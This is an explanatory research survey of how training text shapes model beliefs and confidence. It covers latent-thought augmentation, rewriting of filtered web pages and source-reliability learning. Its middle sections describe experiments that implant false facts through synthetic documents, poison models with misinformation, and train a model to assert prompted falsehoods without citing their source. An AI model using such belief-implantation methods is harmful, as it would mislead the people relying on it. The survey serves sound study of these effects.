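A developer can try to fill in what weak pages omit instead of removing them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that web text is the compressed result of a longer thought process. A writer works through background knowledge and intermediate steps, then publishes mainly the conclusion. If a language model can reconstruct those steps, another model may learn more from the same page.

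Their method works as follows:

1. Software splits each page into passages of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives a passage and the three passages before it. It writes a "latent thought" containing the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage.
3. Software places the thought before the passage in some training examples and after it in others, choosing at random. Special markers separate the thought from the page's own words.
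4. A smaller model trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction. When the thought comes first, the model learns to use reasoning to predict a conclusion. When it comes second, the model learns to reconstruct reasoning from a conclusion.

The researchers tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They trained every version of the model on 8 billion tokens in total. For most versions this meant repeating the same text several times, but one version used enough pages to avoid repetition. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU.

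| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pages repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| Fresh pages | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrased pages | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Passages paired with their thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

The controls help explain where the gain comes from. Paraphrasing a page in several styles helped about as much as finding new pages, so varied wording has some value. Asking the paraphraser to include detailed reasoning added about eight points on MATH, and presenting that reasoning as separate thoughts, paired with the passages they explain, added six more.

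Evidence normally supports a particular claim, so the pairing of each thought with its own passage matters a lot for the question of unsupported text. Ruan and colleagues therefore included a version that mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages without marking them as separate. This version kept about 85% of the gain over repeated pages on MATH and about half on GSM8K. Much of the improvement on MATH therefore seems to come simply from training on written reasoning, rather than from seeing each conclusion next to its own justification.

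GPT-4o-mini is also much more capable than TinyLlama, so the smaller model could simply be learning from a better one. To reduce this dependence, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts only to get the model started and then had the trained model write its own. For each passage $X$, the model generates four candidate thoughts, and the software selects one at random with a probability proportional to its weight:

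$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

Here $Z$ is a candidate thought and $p(Z)$ is its probability without the passage. $p(X \mid Z)$ is the probability of the passage given the thought, and $q(Z \mid X)$ is the probability that the model generates the thought when given the passage. The method favours simple thoughts that make the passage easy to predict. Training on the selected thoughts produced a better model, which generated better thoughts for the next round. MATH scores improved for at least three rounds, so the benefit does not depend entirely on a stronger model generating every thought.

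The formula rewards thoughts that predict the text, whether or not they are true. Suppose a page states that a supplement works. The model gives that statement a probability of 0.90 after the candidate thought "A large trial found a benefit" and 0.05 after "The trials found no effect." If the other terms are equal, the software is 18 times as likely to choose the supportive thought, even if no such trial exists. This is a bigger problem for health claims than for mathematics, where a false result usually has no valid derivation.

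Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, work on a larger scale with a simpler method that doesn't require pairing special passages or repeated rounds of selection. They give an open model the first 2,000 tokens of a document and prompt it to simulate an expert's detailed analysis, concentrating on the difficult parts. They then append the analysis to the document and train on the combined text in the usual way.

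They trained two models of 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, mostly mathematical and educational web pages. Qwen3-8B wrote the analyses, which took up much of the token budget, so the plain-text model trained on about three times as many documents. It still did much worse, averaging 26.2% on five benchmarks compared with 43.9% for the model trained with the added analyses. On GSM8K, the plain-text model scored 19.2% and the other scored 50.1%.

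Some of the gap may come from how well the models present their answers. The evaluation software gave a zero to any answer it could not extract. The plain-text model scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. But the gap remained after both models trained on the same worked solutions. On MATH-500, a smaller set of mathematics problems, the plain-text model then scored 33.8% and the other model 82.4%.

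The method also improved existing models. Wang and colleagues continued training Llama-3.2-3B on 100 billion tokens with added analyses, then trained it on worked solutions. It scored 18.6% on a 2024 competition mathematics test, compared with 5.8% for a version given only the worked solutions. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the analyses from that of 100 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text. The from-scratch experiment is better controlled, but it compares the method only with plain text, so it can't show how much of the gain simple paraphrasing would have produced.

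The trained Llama scored higher on most tests when a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the analyses than when a stronger, related model with 7 billion did. On the same competition test, it scored 17.7% rather than 11.7%. A student model may therefore benefit from a form of reasoning that is easy to learn, as well as from the knowledge in it.

Using the reasoning labels from *Essential-Web v1.0*, Wang and colleagues also found that pages with advanced reasoning received about 50% more tokens of analysis than pages with none. The method therefore adds the most text to pages that already include their reasoning. A list of nine benefits would get some analysis, but less than a page that works through a proof.

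The box game suggests that added reasoning should affect a model's confidence most when it comes before the conclusion. Ruan and colleagues put the reasoning first in about half of their examples, while Wang and colleagues always put the analysis after the document. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes an intermediate option, in which a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points in a page and leaves the original words unchanged. Comparing hedging and calibration across these arrangements would test the theory, but the gains reported for the two 2025 methods are in problem-solving accuracy.

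### Rewriting weak pages and recovering useful ones

Developers are running short of good web text, so they have a reason to rewrite the pages their filters reject. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that mixing filtered web pages with filtered rewrites can match or beat training on twice as much high-quality web text. In the best mixtures, 81.7% of the rewritten documents came from pages that the filter would normally exclude.

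In a sample of 10,000 pages, the quality score of the original page had almost no relation to the score of its rewritten version. Rewriting can therefore turn a poor page into a high-scoring one, which helps anyone who needs more text. But the classifier scores wording, so a page can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top without gaining any evidence for its claims. The new score is also of little use for identifying pages that were weak before rewriting.

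*RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriter to stay faithful to the source. This should reduce the risk that the rewriter invents a study, but it also prevents the rewriter from adding evidence that the source lacks. A faithful rewrite of "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner" would have better prose but still state nine conclusions without evidence.

Whether a model can supply real evidence depends on the claim. In mathematics, it can do so by adding a correct derivation. The derivation supports the result no matter who writes it, and readers can check each step. This may be why the clearest gains from added reasoning are in mathematics.

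If a listicle claims that an evening walk lowers blood sugar, a model could correctly add that working muscles take up sugar from the blood. That explanation gives a reader some reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in practice or how large it is. The evidence for that is the measurements of 48 people on different evenings, which a model can't work out by reasoning about the listicle. A rewriter that sees only the page has to leave them out, recall them from its training or make them up.

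Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for "the reasoning traces underlying each claim", which presumes that every claim has some. If a page makes a false health claim, the model may write a convincing but worthless justification for it, and the resulting text could be worse training material than the bare conclusion. Neither 2025 experiment reports what happens when the source page is wrong, which is when it matters most whether the added reasoning is real evidence or only looks like it.

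A safer way to get supported text from rejected pages is to select the pages that already contain it. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking Latent Value* that a single quality score hides useful differences between pages. They added two labels to the *Essential-Web v1.0* set, including one that records how long a page's information stays useful. They then trained models on pages selected by individual labels and built 12 combined filters from the five most promising labels, which included reasoning depth and educational level.

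The researchers applied their best combined filter to pages just below the top quality tier. They measured results by the model's loss on the correct answers, which is more sensitive than accuracy in small experiments. Training on the selected pages improved results by an average of 12.1% on reasoning tests and 2.0% on knowledge tests, compared with training on unfiltered pages from the same tier. It was also 6.7% better on reasoning tests than training on unfiltered top-tier pages.

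This method leaves the pages as they were written, so it adds no invented evidence. But the filter still doesn't check for evidence. Its strongest signal was whether information is timeless. Of the pages labeled completely timeless, 32.4% contain intermediate or advanced reasoning, compared with 6.3% of the most time-sensitive pages. The time-sensitive group consists mostly of news and editorials, so the filter would discard a newspaper's careful report of a new trial along with its teasers. A listicle about the benefits of walking would pass this part of the filter because its information is timeless.

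## Training experiments on belief: when a model accepts a claim it has read

To test whether a model treats a particular claim as true after training on it, and whether evidence on the page makes any difference, researchers invent a false claim, train a model on text that asserts it, and see how the model then behaves. Benchmark scores don't show either of these things. Ordinary training text would contradict the claim or not mention it, so if the model accepts the claim, the new text is the likely cause. In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

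### Implanting a false fact

The most detailed experiments come from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that had already gone through post-training. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
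2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once.
3. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages, which makes the trained model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Llama trains on the 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages by next-token prediction.

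The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 20 million tokens per claim. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In pretraining, a single claim never makes up half of the documents, and it appears among trillions of tokens about other things. The experiment therefore shows how concentrated training on a claim can change a finished model, and scattered pages may have a different effect during pretraining.

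Slocum and colleagues tested three aspects of belief:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, has to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
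- *Internal representation* is whether the model's internal activity treats the claim like a true statement. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using that activity, then applied it to the implanted claim.

Most of the implanted claims did well on all three. By contrast, when a claim appeared only in the model's instructions, the model used it in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Extra reasoning made little difference to implanted claims. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

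The models did not fully accept claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The models were much more likely to defend false versions of recent events and subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

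Most unsupported claims on the web are plausible, such as "Evening walks lower blood sugar", so they resemble the claims that models accepted most easily. Across models from several families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or rose with model size.

### Evidence, authority and repetition

The synthetic documents in these experiments give invented evidence for their claims. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description included an invented researcher, an invented analysis of 14 million trades and invented brain scans. When later asked to improve a trading algorithm, the trained model named the researcher's 2018 work as part of its basis. The model had learned the false evidence along with the claim, so it could cite research that doesn't exist by repeating its training text rather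 than making something up.

In the closest test of sourced against unsourced claims, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise the documents in one of three ways: attribute everything to well-known people and institutions, attribute it to fictional ones, or remove all names and affiliations. The choice made no difference to how firmly the trained model held the claim. The revisions otherwise changed as little as possible, so the supporting reasoning presumably stayed in all three versions. The result therefore suggests that a prestigious name adds little, but doesn't show whether evidence matters.

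Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. The result is hard to interpret because the revised documents were also more generic, and the test that showed the clearest drop was full of technical language.

The researchers also compared the synthetic documents with plain explanatory text that asserted the claim directly and wasn't written as a news article or textbook chapter. With the same number of tokens, the documents worked better. This comparison comes closer to testing bare assertion, but the two kinds of text also differed in length and format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of evidence either.

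The researchers started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Belief increased substantially when the documents stated the claim more directly or contradicted the background story less, but much less when they were made more realistic. If this also holds for web pages, an article like "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner" is well suited to teaching its claims, because it states each one plainly and then repeats it. The magazine's report might teach the same conclusion less firmly, because it includes remarks on the trial's length and participants.

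Variety in the training documents affects whether a model can use a claim more than whether it repeats the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to write them. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as a wide range of documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about indirect consequences.

A claim that a model has learned from bare repetition may dominate its direct answers without much affecting its other conclusions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. On direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. But in a game that identified a capital from the model's answers to several yes-or-no questions, the game identified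 the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on duplicated text forgot facts faster, an effect that short experiments can miss. Slocum and colleagues found that reusing a smaller set of documents several times worked well for plausible claims. But for one implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief from 80% to 50%. They tested their models without a long period of further training, so the results for plausible claims may overstate how long a model would keep believing a repeated claim during pretraining.

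### Whether doubt survives training

A page may also carry a warning not to believe it. To test whether models learn from such warnings, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. Another version of the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Even the line "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" did not change belief in plausible claims.

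When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised the text as false, but training on the text still increased their belief in it. One plausible reason is that the warning takes up a few dozen tokens, while the next 500 assert the claim, and training makes all of them more probable. The warning is also absent when a user later asks a question.

Only one kind of notice fully prevented belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the instruction was removed, the trained model no longer asserted the facts. The researchers suggest that the training changed the model's role-play but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents, rather than conversations, reduced belief in some claims but did not prevent it for every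 claim.

Some web pages repeat a false claim at length under a short warning. A model could learn a health myth from a page that retells it below the words "This is not true." A good fact-check differs because it argues against the claim throughout.

Some warnings may work better than a flat denial. In an informal forum post, the user gabeorosan reports fine-tuning experiments in which models mostly ignored the sentence "The document below is false". Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, significantly reduced belief. These experiments are much weaker evidence than a full study, but the result makes sense for a next-token predictor, because ordinary text contains many novels and many experts who disagree, but few documents that begin with a statement that they are false.

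Models seem to retain doubt better when it is expressed within the sentence. The second half of Tian and Rizoiu's study uses real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much more realistic share than half of all documents.

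The models were then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly in questions that did not mention arson. Models trained on the misleading posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

The researchers also wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the passages gave the number as 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave it as 183. No model trained on the careful wording asserted arrests for arson, with either number. In half or more of their answers, those models described 24 people as charged over *alleged* deliberately lit fires. The models therefore kept the hedge, which fits the theoretical prediction that a model's wording follows that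 of its training text. The test covers one model and one story, with 12 answers for each version.

Details faded faster than the general impression. With further training, the models exposed to the posts went from giving the exact number 183 in 22 of 48 replies to giving it in 3. They still usually gave a number far above 24, but models trained on neutral text often did too, so the posts account for only part of this error. A page's evidence often consists of details like the exact number. If the same happens with health claims, a model trained on the magazine's report could lose the 48 participants and the 8% difference but keep the conclusion about evening walks.

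Next-token training can also teach models to express doubt usefully when the training text marks it consistently. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text, with notes marking individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models above about 300 million parameters, these markers became a usable signal. When a model's own notes were mostly uncertain, its answer tended to contain fewer claims, and fewer of them were correct. Web pages mark their claims much less consistently than this synthetic text does.

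Training can make a model stop mentioning where it read a claim, as well as stop doubting it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed a false fact in the instructions given to Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model almost always mentioned the source when it used such a fact. They then trained it on documents that came after instructions containing a false fact and treated that fact as common knowledge. They wanted the model to do the same with facts it had not seen in training.

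On simple questions about new facts, the original model used the fact without naming its source in 9% of answers. That share rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other facts, and to 86% with 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. It had learned a general habit of asserting what it was told. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the researchers designed the training to produce this habit. The experiment shows that a model can learn to state facts without naming their source, but it doesn't show that web text, which has no such consistent pattern, teaches models to do this.

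In the same study, the more common method, which implants one fact directly, also made the model worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. Training on a lot of confident false text about one subject may therefore affect a model's judgement about others.

### Which sources a model learns to favour

A model that could tell reliable pages from unreliable ones might accept less from the unreliable ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this idea, used random strings of letters as source labels. Each training statement carried a label and linked an invented alias to a famous person, for example by saying that "xyz" means Cleopatra.

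In the first of two stages, the researchers trained the model on labeled statements about aliases, along with questions and answers about each alias. Statements with one label always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other always contradicted them. In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, some with each label, but no questions. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the statements with the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned.

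The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, statements with a label the model had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable label, a result they could not explain. They also acknowledge that their data are far simpler than web pages.

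A side experiment replaced the random labels with the words "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias stood for, the model showed that it had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. Its answers to questions about the person's life, such as the country they lived in, showed no such difference. Even an ordinary "not" therefore only partly affected what the model learned.

Later work studied features of real pages. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each set in a different style. They trained LLaMA2-7B on both sets and checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

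| Preferred style | Other style | Preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |

The preferences were modest, but they did not depend on the style of the test sentences. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. No version of the biographies gave sources, so the model favoured the formal one only for its style, which is not evidence.

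Li and colleagues propose that a model learns to favour textual features that usually accompany claims other texts agree with. They tested this by adding "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper to some biographies. When other training texts supported one group of newspapers more often than another, the model also preferred that group's claims about other people. It showed almost no preference when both groups were supported equally often. If many pages copy one error, a model could therefore learn to favour the sources that repeat it.

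Li and colleagues trained a model on two conflicting claims, and style had some influence on which one it favored. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues found that names and institutions made no difference, but they had trained a model on thousands of documents that all agreed, so it had no competing source to prefer. Signs of reliability may therefore matter most on disputed questions and least on subjects where nearly all pages make the same unsupported claim.

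### Junk text and source labels

Text of little value can also do harm by taking up space. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how much knowledge each model stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

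They then mixed useful text with junk at a ratio of one to seven. The table gives rough estimates of useful knowledge per parameter, calculated from the reported losses relative to a junk-free model with 100 exposures.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 0.67 |
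| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 0.5 |

When the model saw each fact 100 times, adding junk cut the knowledge it stored by a factor of 20, even though it saw the useful text just as often as without the junk. The loss was much smaller for facts that appeared more often. Junk of this kind therefore does the most harm to rare knowledge, such as the details of a single trial.

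Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned from the text alone that documents with this token were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page.

The factor of 20 is a poor estimate of the harm from unsupported text. The experiment's data was seven-eighths junk, while the six web formats where unsupported text seems most likely hold only 22.8% of tokens. Junk also differs from unsupported text. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, usefulness in this experiment depends on how often documents cover a subject, not on whether they agree with other text. By that standard, a health claim repeated in a thousand listicles would be useful knowledge, and a carefully documented trial could be junk if no other document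 covered it.

Extraction normally discards a page's address, but a developer can put it back. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this on real web text. Its method puts the address before each document for most of pretraining, then leaves it out at the end so that the finished model also works without one. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt also improved the model's performance on some tasks and reduced harmful output. These gains are in general performance and are much smaller than the tenfold improvement with invented biographies. They don't show whether the model was more cautious about claims from unreliable sites, and the study did not examine how the addresses interact with post-training.

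Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring the type of text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in models trained on artificial languages, where the researchers controlled exactly what each label revealed. Perhaps the labels had usually made that inference unnecessary during training. With longer prompts, the models caught up. People often ask chatbots short questions with no source attached, so a model that relied on web addresses in training might have less idea which kind of writer to imitate.

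A web address identifies a publisher, which is useful if the publisher's pages are consistently reliable or unreliable. It can distinguish a medical journal from a supplement shop, but not the newspaper's full report on evening walks from the two-line teaser, because both come from the same site.

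## Tracing stated confidence back to training documents

Experiments with implanted claims start from chosen documents and look for their effects. Researchers can also work backwards from a model's output to the training documents that contributed to it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this for the confidence that models state as a number, in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked whether that number depends more on documents about the question or on documents that merely contain language about confidence and probability.

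### How TracVC works

The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and compare the results. That is far too expensive to do for each document, so Xia and colleagues built a cheaper method called TracVC, for "Tracing Verbalized Confidence". It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question. It then receives a request for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that its answer is correct.
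2. A search engine finds ten *content-related* training documents, which share words with the question and answer, and ten *confidence-related* ones, which share words with the request and the stated probability. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words.
3. Software estimates how much each document influenced the model's output.
4. It compares every content-related document with every confidence-related one and counts which has more influence.

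The third step uses loss gradients. A text's gradient shows how its loss would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, a training step on one also makes the other more probable. TracVC measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

$$\psi(d \mid c) = \frac{\nabla \ell(w, d) \cdot \nabla \ell(w, (q, a, p, c))}{\|\nabla \ell(w, d)\|\;\|\nabla \ell(w, (q, a, p, c))\|}$$

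Here $d$ is a training document, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the request for a probability and $c$ the probability the model states. $\ell$ is the loss, and $w$ stands for the model's input embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token as it enters the model.

The summary measure, the *content-over-confidence ratio*, divides the wins of the content-related documents by their losses. With $T_i$ and $F_i$ as the content-related and confidence-related documents for question $i$,

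$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\sum_i \#\{(d^t, d^f) \in T_i \times F_i : \psi(d^t \mid c_i) > \psi(d^f \mid c_i)\}}{\sum_i \#\{(d^t, d^f) \in T_i \times F_i : \psi(d^t \mid c_i) < \psi(d^f \mid c_i)\}}$$

Suppose a question has three content-related documents, which score 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04, and three confidence-related documents, which score 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06. The document with 0.30 scores higher than all three confidence-related documents, and the other two score lower than all three, so the ratio of wins to losses is 3/6 = 0.5. With ten documents of each kind, each question adds 100 comparisons.

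### Results

Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from five sets. They mainly tested instruction-tuned OLMo models, earlier relatives of Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. The table gives the ratios over all questions.

| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents | Both | Both, without the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
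| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Confidence-related documents won more often for OLMo2-13B, and content-related documents won more often for the two smaller models. For each model, the combined ratio of content-related to confidence-related wins was on the same side of 1 in all five question sets. But the margins were modest. A ratio of 0.78 means content-related documents won about 44% of comparisons, and a ratio of 1.42 means they won about 59%.

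Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily. But they tested only one model with more than 8 billion parameters, OLMo2-13B, so the difference could equally come from something else about that model.

For that model, the ratio was higher on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong. Perhaps its training data contained text similar to the questions it got right. The smaller OLMo models did not show this pattern, and the ratio had no statistically significant relation to a model's accuracy across question sets.

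Post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, or on tasks with automatically checked answers, raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, but not for either OLMo 2 model. The ratios generally stayed on the same side of 1, which Xia and colleagues take as a hint that pretraining determines whether a model's ratio is above or below 1. However, they compared only models that had already gone through some instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't show what ratio a base model would start with.

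### Problems with the influence scores

The last column of the table shows that the ratios hardly changed when Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the model's stated probability. This raises serious doubt about whether the scores trace that probability, because removing it should make a difference if they do. Xia and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that the method is robust. The question, the answer and the request seem to determine most of the result, so it is hard to say that the documents influenced the model's choice of 0.9 over 0.6.

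The request also has the same wording every time, so the search for confidence-related documents probably returns much the same ten for every question, while the content-related documents change. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that gradient methods tend to return documents that resemble a task's template, and corrected for this. TracVC has no such correction, so its confidence-related documents might score higher than the content-related ones because they resemble the request, regardless of their effect on the model's confidence.

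Word overlap matters at two points in the method. BM25 shortlists documents by shared words, so it can miss a relevant document that uses different ones. The method then compares gradients for the input embeddings only. A text affects only the entries for its own tokens, so only tokens that occur in both texts can add to the similarity. Xia and colleagues point out that these gradients also carry information back from the model's higher layers, so the score depends on more than the number of shared words.

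A shortlist based on words can also leave out the most influential documents. Chang and colleagues searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for passages behind the factual predictions of a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but their gradient method was better at finding ones that made the model more likely to give the right answer after one more training step. Many of the passages that had this effect did not state the fact but reinforced the model's tendency to predict common names or types of answer.

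*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) gives some support for using input embeddings. It argued that gradients there suffer less from cancellation, in which the effects of different training examples offset each other. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared layers by adding wrong labels to training data, removing the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retraining. In the larger models they tested, early and middle attention layers usually identified the mislabeled examples better than the embeddings did. For Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method beat removing examples at random. These were classification tasks, so the best layer for tracing stated confidence is still unknown.

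TracVC's conclusions also depend on how one summarises the scores. In the worked example, the content-related documents have the higher average score, 0.13 against 0.09, but score lower in most comparisons. Similarly, for OLMo2-13B, content-related documents had higher average scores, but the ratio was below 1. For OLMo-7B, the ratio was above 1, even though the most influential pretraining document was confidence-related on more than half of the questions. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less. Vitel and Chhabra found that voting based on ranks often worked better than averaging, which would support that preference, but on Mistral 7B voting made cosine similarity, the measure TracVC uses, work worse.

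Another problem is that Xia and colleagues searched an index of Dolma 1.7, an earlier corpus from the same institute, rather than the OLMo 2 pretraining data. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the OLMo 2 pretraining mix are web pages from another collection, DCLM-Baseline. Only about 107 billion tokens, or 2.7%, come from the parts of Dolma 1.7 that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists, such as academic papers and Wikipedia. Some web pages may be in both collections, but the search could easily have returned pages that the OLMo 2 models never saw. The post-training ratios do not have this problem, and they show the same contrast between OLMo2-13B and OLMo2-7B.

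Even a perfect version of TracVC would not show what models learn from unsupported text. It traces a stated confidence such as 0.9, not the assertive prose of a teaser or an SEO page, and it doesn't check whether the content-related documents give evidence. For a question about evening walks, both "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner" and the magazine's report of the trial would count as content-related. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model has good grounds for its confidence. Labelling the retrieved documents by whether they give evidence would be an easy improvement.

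*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. These results fit the idea that stated confidence is partly a habit, but they do not identify the training text or the stage of training that produced it.

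### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

More accurate influence estimates also help show what kind of document a model draws on for an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated influence on each answer.

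The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the 5 million documents searched contained answers to many of the individual steps.

The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for calculating it in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but most pairs of factual questions showed no such pattern.

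This contrast suggests that unsupported text could matter most for questions that resemble factual ones. For a question such as "Does walking after dinner lower blood sugar?", pages that state the answer may influence the model directly, whether or not they give evidence. The findings for mathematics fit the theoretical argument that conclusions stated without evidence do little to help a model judge claims it has not seen. However, the mathematical tasks were very simple, and a model may not weigh medical evidence the way it calculates a slope.

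The same approach could show whether stated confidence is a general habit. If it is, the same documents should influence a model's stated confidence on many unrelated questions, much as the slope documents influenced many slope questions. Ruis and colleagues did not examine confidence or include the fine-tuning data, and their 5 million documents contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the models' training data.

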